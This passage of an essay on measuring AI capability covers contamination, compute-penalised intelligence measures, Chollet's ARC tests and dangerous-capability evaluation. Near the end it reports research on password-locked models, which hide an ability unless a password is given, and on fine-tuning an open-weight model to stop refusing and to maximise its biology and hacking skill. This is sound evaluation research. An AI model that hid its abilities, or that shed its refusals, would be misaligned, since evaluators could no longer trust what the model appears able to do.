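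The predecessor, Kimi K3, is also an awkward baseline because it was weak at hacking for a model of its general ability. NIST, the US standards agency, reported tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes in which Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safeguards block advanced questions about hacking. If so, Kimi K3 also lacked hacking material, yet it scored far below the new model. The extra reinforcement learning might account for the difference, but nobody outside Moonshot can separate its effect from that of the data.

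A filter can only remove what it recognises, and a capable model may work out the missing information from what remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless, filtered data as an open question. Results from image generators give some reason to expect that they can. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained generators only on images that a safety filter had approved, and they still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 23.1% when the training images came from the web. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is less effective at preventing tendencies such as producing toxic content than at removing scientific facts, because those tendencies don't require precise knowledge. Hacking is probably between the two, since an attacker needs precise details about the target but a model can often get them by reading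 the target's code.

### Which successes to correct for

The evidence supports correcting scores for contamination without discounting the recall of hazardous content. To distinguish the two, an evaluator can ask whether the model would still succeed outside the test. If a model has memorised the answer to question 47 of a mathematics benchmark, the evaluator should replace the question, because that answer helps with nothing else. A memorised procedure for producing a toxin should count in full because it would work just as well in a laboratory.

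Some test questions fall under both parts of this rule. Suppose a model recalls a published exploit for an old flaw in pump software. If the test is meant to measure how well the model finds new flaws, this success is contamination. But the exploit still works against every water company that hasn't installed the update. An evaluator who replaced all the old flaws with new ones would get a better estimate of the model's skill but miss this danger. The solution is to test both kinds of flaw and report the scores separately, because an average would hide which danger the model poses.

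The most serious objection to counting recall in full is that somebody had already written down whatever a model memorised. If the text is on the public internet, a would-be attacker could have found it with a search engine, so the model has added little. A developer that counted every recalled fact could end up restricting a model over information available in a university library. O'Brien and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that when a model can answer only because it has a search tool, people could use the search tool themselves.

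This objection is partly right, but the model's answer should be discounted only if the information is easy to get, whether the model memorised it or worked it out. A trial with novices will show how easy it is, if the group without the model has a search engine. If both groups do equally well, the model's knowledge shouldn't trigger a threshold. If the group with the model does better, the model has made the harm easier, even if it memorised every detail. It may, for example, have combined details from forty papers that a novice would never have found or understood.

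The objection is stronger against tests that have no comparison group. A high score on WMDP-Bio shows that a model has learned certain facts, many of which a determined reader could look up. That is a good reason to run the more expensive trial with novices, but by itself it is a weak reason to halt development.

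## Measures of intelligence that charge for computation

Evaluators can expose memorised answers by changing the questions, but this doesn't address systems that solve new problems by using an enormous amount of computation. Some theorists have tried to address this by defining intelligence so that using more computation lowers the score. The best-known formal definition doesn't penalise computation, and the paper that introduced it explains why.

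### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything the agent acts in, such as a maze or a game. It sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it does best by always guessing one.

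The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
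- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of description halves it.

An environment with a 5-bit description therefore counts 32,768 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

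Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also admit that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

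The formula does not account for how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second, because the environment waits for each move.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong." They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, there is no need to mention the limits, and if somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that machines built with it weren't intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat efficiency as separate from intelligence.

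They give the same answer to Block's lookup table. If a machine could really succeed in so many environments, they wouldn't care whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

The measure does penalise slow learning. If an agent has to try a thousand codes on a lock, it may have missed most of the reward by the time the lock opens. But if it calculates for a thousand years before entering the right code on its first try, it loses nothing. Universal intelligence therefore penalises brute force only when the agent's failed attempts take place in the environment.

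### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI, which Hutter (2000) proposed as a theoretical ideal in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. At each turn, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It then works out the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one.

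Nobody can build AIXI. Its weights depend on finding the shortest program for each environment, and no general method can do that, because no method can tell in every case whether a program will run forever. Even with the weights, planning would take far too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations per turn, there are 10^20 ways the next ten turns could go.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) suggested that an algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's choice, although nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that no algorithm can do this. An algorithm can do it for a slightly weaker agent, whose expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the maximum.

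Hutter's treatment of encryption shows that a measure of intelligence that ignores computation treats breaking a good cipher as a trivial problem. Someone who uses the RSA method publishes a very large number and keeps its two prime factors secret. Anyone who finds the factors can read the messages. A program that finds them by trying every possibility is only a few lines long, so AIXI, which has no limit on computation, would have almost nothing to learn. In practice, the messages stay secret because factoring takes so long.

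Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. On each turn, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the length and time limits that has such a proof.

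The limits apply to the candidate programs, not to AIXItl itself, which needs about t × 2^l steps per turn. For programs of up to 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), that is roughly 10^301 times as long as a single program would take. The initial search for proofs usually takes even longer. AIXItl is a computable agent that can match every program of a given size by brute force, but the computation this takes does not lower its score. Hutter says its exhaustive search is inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in the quality of the results.

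### Bounded rationality and the cost of thinking

The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon, by contrast, started with decision makers who have little time and limited ability to calculate. From the 1950s onward, he argued that people can't choose the best of all available options, though economic theory usually assumed that they do. He studied what they might do instead. One strategy, which he called satisficing, is to set an "aspiration level" and stop at the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000 without trying to work out whether a better one will come.

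This describes many decisions well, but it leaves open how high the aspiration level should be. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise its expected reward after subtracting the cost of deliberation. That leads to a regress, because working out how long to think also takes thought, and may be harder than the original decision.

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoided the regress by asking which program a designer should install, and no longer which deliberation an agent should choose. They define a bounded-optimal program as

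l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs that can run on it, E is the environment (or a range of environments with known probabilities), and V is the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in E. Unlike in Legg and Hutter's environments, time passes in E while the program computes, so a chess program that needs 10^50 times the allowed time to find the perfect move loses on time.

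Some program always meets this definition. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Far fewer of these play legal chess, but at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. They prove that if every second subtracts the same amount c from the score, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the expected reward from its answer and t is its running time. Suppose a correctly sorted letter earns 100 points and each second subtracts 6. The table compares five possible reading procedures, each making half as many errors as the one before, on a slow machine and on one twice as fast.

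| Running time on the slow machine | Letters sorted correctly | Net score, slow machine | Net score, fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60% | 54 | 57 |
| 2 seconds | 80% | 68 | 74 |
| 3 seconds | 90% | 72 | 81 |
| 4 seconds | 95% | 71 | 83 |
| 5 seconds | 97.5% | 67.5 | 82.5 |

On the slow machine, it's best to stop after three seconds, because a fourth would earn 5 more points but incur a time penalty of 6. The fast machine does the same additional work in half a second, for a penalty of only 3, so the best choice becomes the procedure that takes four seconds on the slow machine. If there were a fixed deadline and no penalty for time before it, the best choice would be the most accurate procedure that finished in time.

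Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to people. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths recommend that researchers describe the problem a mind has to solve, the strategies a brain could use, and the time and effort each takes. The researchers then work out which strategy best balances results against time and effort, and compare it with what people do.

On this account, some apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save time. People who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. But if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, stopping early may be right. Lieder and Griffiths are explaining why people think as they do, and they can do that without claiming that a person who thinks for longer is less intelligent.

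### Levin's charge for running time

In bounded optimality, the price of time comes from the problem, such as the 6 points a second in the sorting example. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proposed a measure in 1973 that sets its own price. As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, define it,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)], over all programs p that output x.

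They count running time in steps and not in seconds, since the complexity of an object shouldn't depend on how fast somebody's computer is.

The logarithm comes from universal search, which runs all programs in parallel until one solves the problem. Each program gets half as much time as a program one bit shorter. If the right program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, the search will find it within about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, which is the program's length in bits (20) plus the logarithm of its running time (about 10). So each additional bit of Kt doubles the search time, whether it comes from a longer program or a slower one.

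The table compares this with a linear charge of one bit per thousand steps, for a program that is 100 bits long.

| Steps | Kt | Total with a linear charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 110 | 101 |
| 1 million | 120 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 130 | 1,000,100 |
| 1 trillion | 140 | About 1 billion |

A billionfold increase in running time raises Kt by only 27%. The table that McDermott's compiler unrolls from a model of Aunt Bertha's mind is a more extreme example. If the table has 10^12,000 entries, writing it out takes at least that many steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 40,000. So the table's Kt is only about 40,000 bits (five kilobytes) higher than the length of the model.

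Blind search scores less well under Kt. A program that finds a secret 40-bit string by testing every string may need 2^40 steps, which adds 40 bits to its Kt. Storing the string in the program would also add 40 bits, so brute force has no advantage over memorisation. By contrast, storing a million digits of π takes about 3.3 million bits, while a 1,000-bit program that calculated them in a trillion steps would have a Kt of only 1,040. Adding the logarithm of the running time can therefore distinguish heavy computation that exploits a pattern from brute force.

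This works because Kt measures how hard an answer is to find. It's much less clear why a logarithm should also determine the penalty on a finished system's score. *CPR-IE* (Jiang, 2026) uses one this way, multiplying measures of compression and prediction and dividing the result by [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ, where T is the quantity of resources used, T₀ is a reference quantity, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

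Suppose the two systems that attack a water supply, one for $10 and the other for $10 million, are otherwise equal and γ is 1. The cheap system scores almost nine times as high as the costly one if T₀ is $10, but only 1.7 times as high if T₀ is $10 million.

Jiang derives the logarithm from the assumption that equal proportional increases in resources add equal burdens. Well above the reference quantity, going from $1,000 to $10,000 therefore counts about as much as going from $1 million to $10 million. That might suit an engineer comparing designs of very different sizes, but for someone who has to raise the money, the second increase is a much larger burden. Jiang presents the formula as a way to compare efficiency, not as a definition of intelligence.

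### Tests built on Kt

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to design the C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12. It alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g, so the next letter is g.

Each sequence must have only one reasonable continuation. The designers would reject the sequence a, b, b, c, c because "each letter one more time than the last" predicts another c, while "one a, then every letter twice" predicts d, and both rules are about equally simple. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people's results on the original test correlated with the calculated difficulty and with their scores on IQ tests. But specialised programs can also do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which led Hernández-Orallo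 and Dowe to conclude that the C-test measures only part of intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updated the idea by using a small language model as the reference computer. The sequences now draw on general knowledge. For example, one lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, beginning with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The "program" is a hint in English that lets the small model continue the sequence. The hint counts for more bits the less likely the model finds it after reading the sequence, so a hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The measure then adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses.

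An automated process generated 151 sequences, of which 51 passed every check with the model Qwen3-14B as the reference. Twelve other models then tried to give the next five terms. Across all twelve models, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so models failed more often on harder sequences. When the difficulty measure left out running time, the correlation was −0.78. Including running time makes little difference because a thousand tokens add only 10 bits and sixteen thousand add 14, while the hardest sequence has a Kt of about 380.

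Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, scored about 160 bits. If Qwen3-14B's probabilities guided a universal search, finding a 160-bit answer could take up to 2^160 steps, or about 10^48, far more than any computer could perform. GPT-5.6 Sol must have needed far fewer steps, presumably because it recognises patterns to which the small model assigns low probability. The scale also depends on the reference model. With Qwen3-14B, the test extends 190 bits past the difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls below a third, but with Phi-4, another small model, it extends only 9 bits past that point.

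These tests use running time to calculate how difficult a question is, but they don't lower a model's score for using a lot of computation to answer it. A model that found the pattern after a million tokens would get the same mark as one that saw it immediately. Legg and Hutter suggest Kt as a computable substitute for K in their measure, but this would likewise count the environment's running time and not the agent's.

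### Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

Many definitions of intelligence mention efficiency. Legg and Hutter quote Ray Kurzweil, who describes intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, and Pei Wang, who describes it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires skills. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) divides gains in explanatory knowledge by the resources used, but lets the user choose whether to count time, computation or samples. That choice can change which of two systems ranks higher if one needs fewer samples and the other needs less computation.

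One reason to count efficiency is that heavy computation may be a sign of poor understanding. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) argues that excessive computation may reflect brute-force search rather than structured reasoning. Legg and Hutter come close to agreeing when they say that someone who solves a problem in the very long run, by trying a vast number of solutions, might not need much intelligence. But this argument treats computation as evidence of how a system works, and better evidence may be available. If a system that used a trillion tokens also solves changed versions of the problem and can explain each step, its token use is no longer a good reason to think it was guessing.

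Legg and Hutter's claim that resource limits are unnecessary is weak, because their environments set no time limit on an agent's next move. The claim would be true if slow agents automatically did worse, as they do in tournament chess. Two real machines could have the same universal intelligence even if only one of them could answer within a human lifetime. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives the highest score to AIXI, which no machine could run.

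The rat is a better argument, because we don't ordinarily deduct points for a large brain. We do consider time, though. If two students get full marks, one in an hour and the other in ten, most people would call the faster one cleverer. This is probably partly because the faster student would go further with ten hours and a harder exam, in which case speed is a sign of greater ability and doesn't need a separate reward. But some people would still prefer the faster student even if both could eventually solve the same problems, and the rat example gives them no reason to change their minds.

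It may be impossible to settle this by examining the word "intelligence" more closely. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a proposed definition of a vague, familiar concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. A good definition should be exact, simple, useful to science and fairly close to ordinary usage. For example, biologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales, although people had long called them fish. Carnap also found that people used "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and an event's long-run frequency, and that no single definition could cover both.

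People seem to use "intelligence" both for what a system can do and for how efficiently it does it. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over the word by reporting the two separately. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does this for energy. It notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and proposes ways to report how efficiently a system uses energy, but doesn't offer them as a universal score for intelligence.

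Even researchers who define intelligence as efficiency may not count computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar games, measures efficiency by the number of moves. A system that computes for an hour between moves gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

### Bounded optimality on a larger machine

*MAAC* also cites Simon to argue that bounded rationality makes efficiency a property of cognition and not merely an engineering concern. This is a fair claim about how a limited mind should work, but it doesn't imply that success on a larger machine is worth less. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the designer compares programs on a fixed machine M, not one machine with another. The price of M matters only if someone includes it in the value of the outcome.

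Suppose the best possible chess program for a phone wins 60% of its games against a group of grandmasters. A badly written program on a supercomputer wins 90%, although the best program for that computer would win 99%. Only the phone's program is bounded-optimal, but the supercomputer's program is the stronger player, and its 90% score shouldn't be lowered because a better program is possible.

If a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as quickly, its best result can't be worse in an environment where speed either raises the score or has no effect on it. In the sorting example, the best score rises from 72 on the slow machine to 83 on the fast one. A postal service might still prefer the slow machine if the fast one cost an additional 15 points per letter, which would reduce its net score to 68. But that deduction would reflect the postal service's budget,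 and the fast machine would still sort more letters correctly.

An evaluator applying bounded optimality to the attack on the water supply would first have to decide what machine the attacker has. The program that needs $10 million of computation is worthless to an attacker with $1,000, because it will never finish. If the attacker can afford to run it, it does the same damage as the cheap program, and the theory gives no reason to lower its score further for needing a larger machine.

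## Learning from few examples as the measure of intelligence

A developer with unlimited training data can get a system to do almost any one task well, even if the system couldn't learn anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concludes that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from that practice.

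We call good chess players intelligent because they must have learned the game, presumably with an ability that would also let them learn other subjects. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet credits the intelligence to the researchers who created the program, much as Block credits the programmers of his conversation machine.

### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task and writes a program for it, and the program then faces new situations without the learner's help. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the learner. In simplified form, each task contributes

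(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the program's average score on new situations.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing from both the learner's initial knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the learner had before it started.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives during practice, again as a share of the solution.

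Chollet measures these shares by the length of the shortest program, as in Kolmogorov complexity. The full formula also weights each task by its importance, averages over all tasks and penalises a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time.

Suppose systems A and B both learn a card game well enough to win 90% of their games. Each starts with 10% of the solution, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each practice game provides information worth 2% of the solution. A needs 20 games, so its experience is 0.4 and its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. B misses most of the information in each game and needs 95 games, so its experience is 1.9 and its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.225. Experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts information again if a slow learner failed to absorb it the first time. A scores four times as high as B, although they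 play equally well.

The scores would be the same if A spent a year on a supercomputer between games and B ran on a phone. Chollet mentions that others could add penalties for computation, time, energy or risk, but he leaves them out because he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful target for AI research. So brute force lowers a system's score only when the attempts bring in new information from outside. Searching through a billion possibilities internally doesn't lower the score, which is also true of the universal intelligence measure.

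However, a system that relies on stored answers scores badly. Block's table contains every reply before practice begins, so it has nothing left to generalise and scores zero. Chollet doesn't penalise knowledge just for being extensive. A language model that has read a trillion words on other subjects loses almost nothing from its score for them when it learns the card game, because only information relevant to the game counts against it.

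### The first ARC test and o3

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test intelligence under this definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right.

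The test limits experience by giving only a few examples of each rule and keeping some tasks private. To control for priors, it assumes only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. The tasks use no words or learned symbols.

ARC-AGI-1 didn't originally control for computation, and brute force did well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and by then simple enumeration could reach up to 50%.

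In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did far better on ARC-AGI than any earlier language model. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, reported results on 100 semi-private tasks at two settings in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It later recalculated the costs of these runs from the price of a related model.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
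|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

With the larger budget, the model solved about 12 more tasks for $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 per additional task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. Only the cheaper result qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. ARC Prize then required every reported result to include efficiency, using cost as a first approximation of it.

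By Chollet's formula, the more expensive o3 run was the more intelligent one. Both runs started with the same prior knowledge and saw the same few examples, so the larger budget increased o3's skill without increasing its experience. Counting cost against a run depends on a further belief, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* expresses by describing true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

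ARC Prize didn't think the result came from brute force alone, since no amount of computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. But OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

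### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules that take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds on the first test, and at least two people solved each task. Neither setting of the released o3 scored above 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest reached 24% at $0.20 a task. The 2026 winner reached 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The contest limits computing to $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize, or about 42 cents each. That is roughly a sixtieth of what o3 cost per task on the easier first test with its smaller budget.

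By then, both tests no longer fully controlled for a model's prior experience. A developer can have a model invent millions of new grid puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. The private tasks would then resemble puzzles the model had practised, even if it had never seen the tasks themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning still used the right colours.

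ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected games that resembled existing ones, and required that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. They made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public set would help less.

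The score for a level is the ratio of the human baseline to the number of actions the system took, squared, with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. The baseline is roughly the number of actions taken by the median person who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human median number of actions, partly because running the test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The score counts actions in the game but not the reasoning between them, so it is closer to Chollet's definition than cost per task is.

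The best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By September, GPT-6 had reached almost 100%. The table shows selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model and month of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
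| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The software that connects a model to the games accounts for some of the increase. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of this software. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard version, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, and reached 99.9% with a version that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. An evaluator who used only the standard version would have underestimated what the model could do.

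At its highest reasoning setting, with its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed. Astra therefore learned from less experience than people did but cost about 18 times as much per game as a person who completed it, and about 25 times as much as one who didn't. An evaluator would rank it above people when counting actions but below them when counting dollars.

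More reasoning also made the run cheaper. With reasoning switched off, Astra's run cost $23,457 and scored 96.7%, compared with 98.6% at the highest setting. Presumably, more reasoning per move led to fewer wasted moves, and every move requires another call to the model. A penalty on tokens per move would have favoured switching reasoning off, even though that cost more overall.

### Objections to the measure

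Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the formula depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can add a constant to every length. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. If another language adds a million bits to both lengths, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which moves the same task from very easy to almost as hard as possible. Fixing the language in advance removes the ambiguity, but no algorithm can calculate these lengths or even approximate them to within a fixed margin.

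Chollet agrees that it's impractical to measure priors fully. He proposes comparing only systems with similar priors and counting how much practice each needs. This works reasonably well for two people playing an unfamiliar game, but it's much less convincing for two language models whose developers keep the training data secret. The Gemini 3 result suggests that even ARC Prize couldn't tell how much practice the models had received.

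Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained only on about a thousand ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still an unsolved test of learning efficiency, setting aside language models and systems that train on large amounts of synthetic data. That seems right, since near-perfect scores from models whose prior practice is unknown can't show that they learn efficiently. However, a model trained only on ARC puzzles is no use for judging whether a commercial model is dangerous.

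It's also unclear how far ability at ARC puzzles extends to anything else. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small both did well on the grid puzzles and badly on the games, although the designers intended both formats to test how people handle novelty. Results can vary just as much within ARC-AGI-3. Software that researchers wrote after studying a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

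ARC Prize replies that its first two tests detected real advances. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose when models began to reason before answering, and ARC-AGI-2 scores rose as coding agents became useful. This is some evidence that the tests track a broader ability, but scores on many other benchmarks rose over the same period. ARC Prize also says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format with fixed rules and clear goals, and that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Chollet thinks a good benchmark should come with statistical evidence that success on it predicts success in the real world. For a threshold on biological weapons, that would mean evidence that models that learn games quickly also learn laboratory methods quickly.

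The formula gives a low score to a system that learns slowly but ends up extremely skilled. If B practised for another 10,000 games and became the best player in the world, the extra experience could still lower its score. Gurevich doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, and quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks what real phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to capture.

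Chollet wants a definition that will lead researchers towards flexible systems, and giving B a low score makes sense for that purpose. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that tests of performance, of human cognitive abilities and of skill acquisition measure three different quantities, so they can give different results for the same system without any of them being wrong.

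The objection rules out using the formula on its own for a risk threshold. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when doing that task is the whole aim. An attacker who wants a working exploit has that aim. If a model can already write one, the danger to the water company is the same however many examples the model learned from.

### What a fast learner could become

Learning efficiency matters more when a model scores below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and two open-weight models both score 40%. An evaluator who tested the models only as released would see no difference between them, but one would reach 70% after training on 500 worked examples and the other after 500,000. If specialists charge $20 per example, an attacker would need $10,000 for the first model and $10 million for the second.

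Chollet's formula doesn't measure this difference, because it penalises relevant prior knowledge as well as practice. Suppose a third system, C, starts with 90% of what it needs for the card game and wins 90% of its games after only two practice games, an experience of 0.04. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.06, so it scores 0.9 × 0.06 / (0.9 + 0.04), or about 0.06. A scores almost 16 times as high as C but needs ten times as much practice. If the skill were dangerous, C would be the more urgent problem, since almost anyone could give it the little practice it needs. An evaluator needs to know how much more training a particular model requires, regardless of whether it learns quickly because it is clever or because it already knows most of the subject.

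The data-filtering experiments show how much that knowledge matters, since the filtered models remained well behind even after long retraining. But in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. So a model that improves very quickly may already have had a skill that the original test failed to bring out.

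### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

An evaluator can do what an attacker would do to find out how much a model could improve. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the experiment, which the researchers called malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous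 capability.

The retrained model did worse in both subjects than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, it added little or nothing to what other open-weight models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

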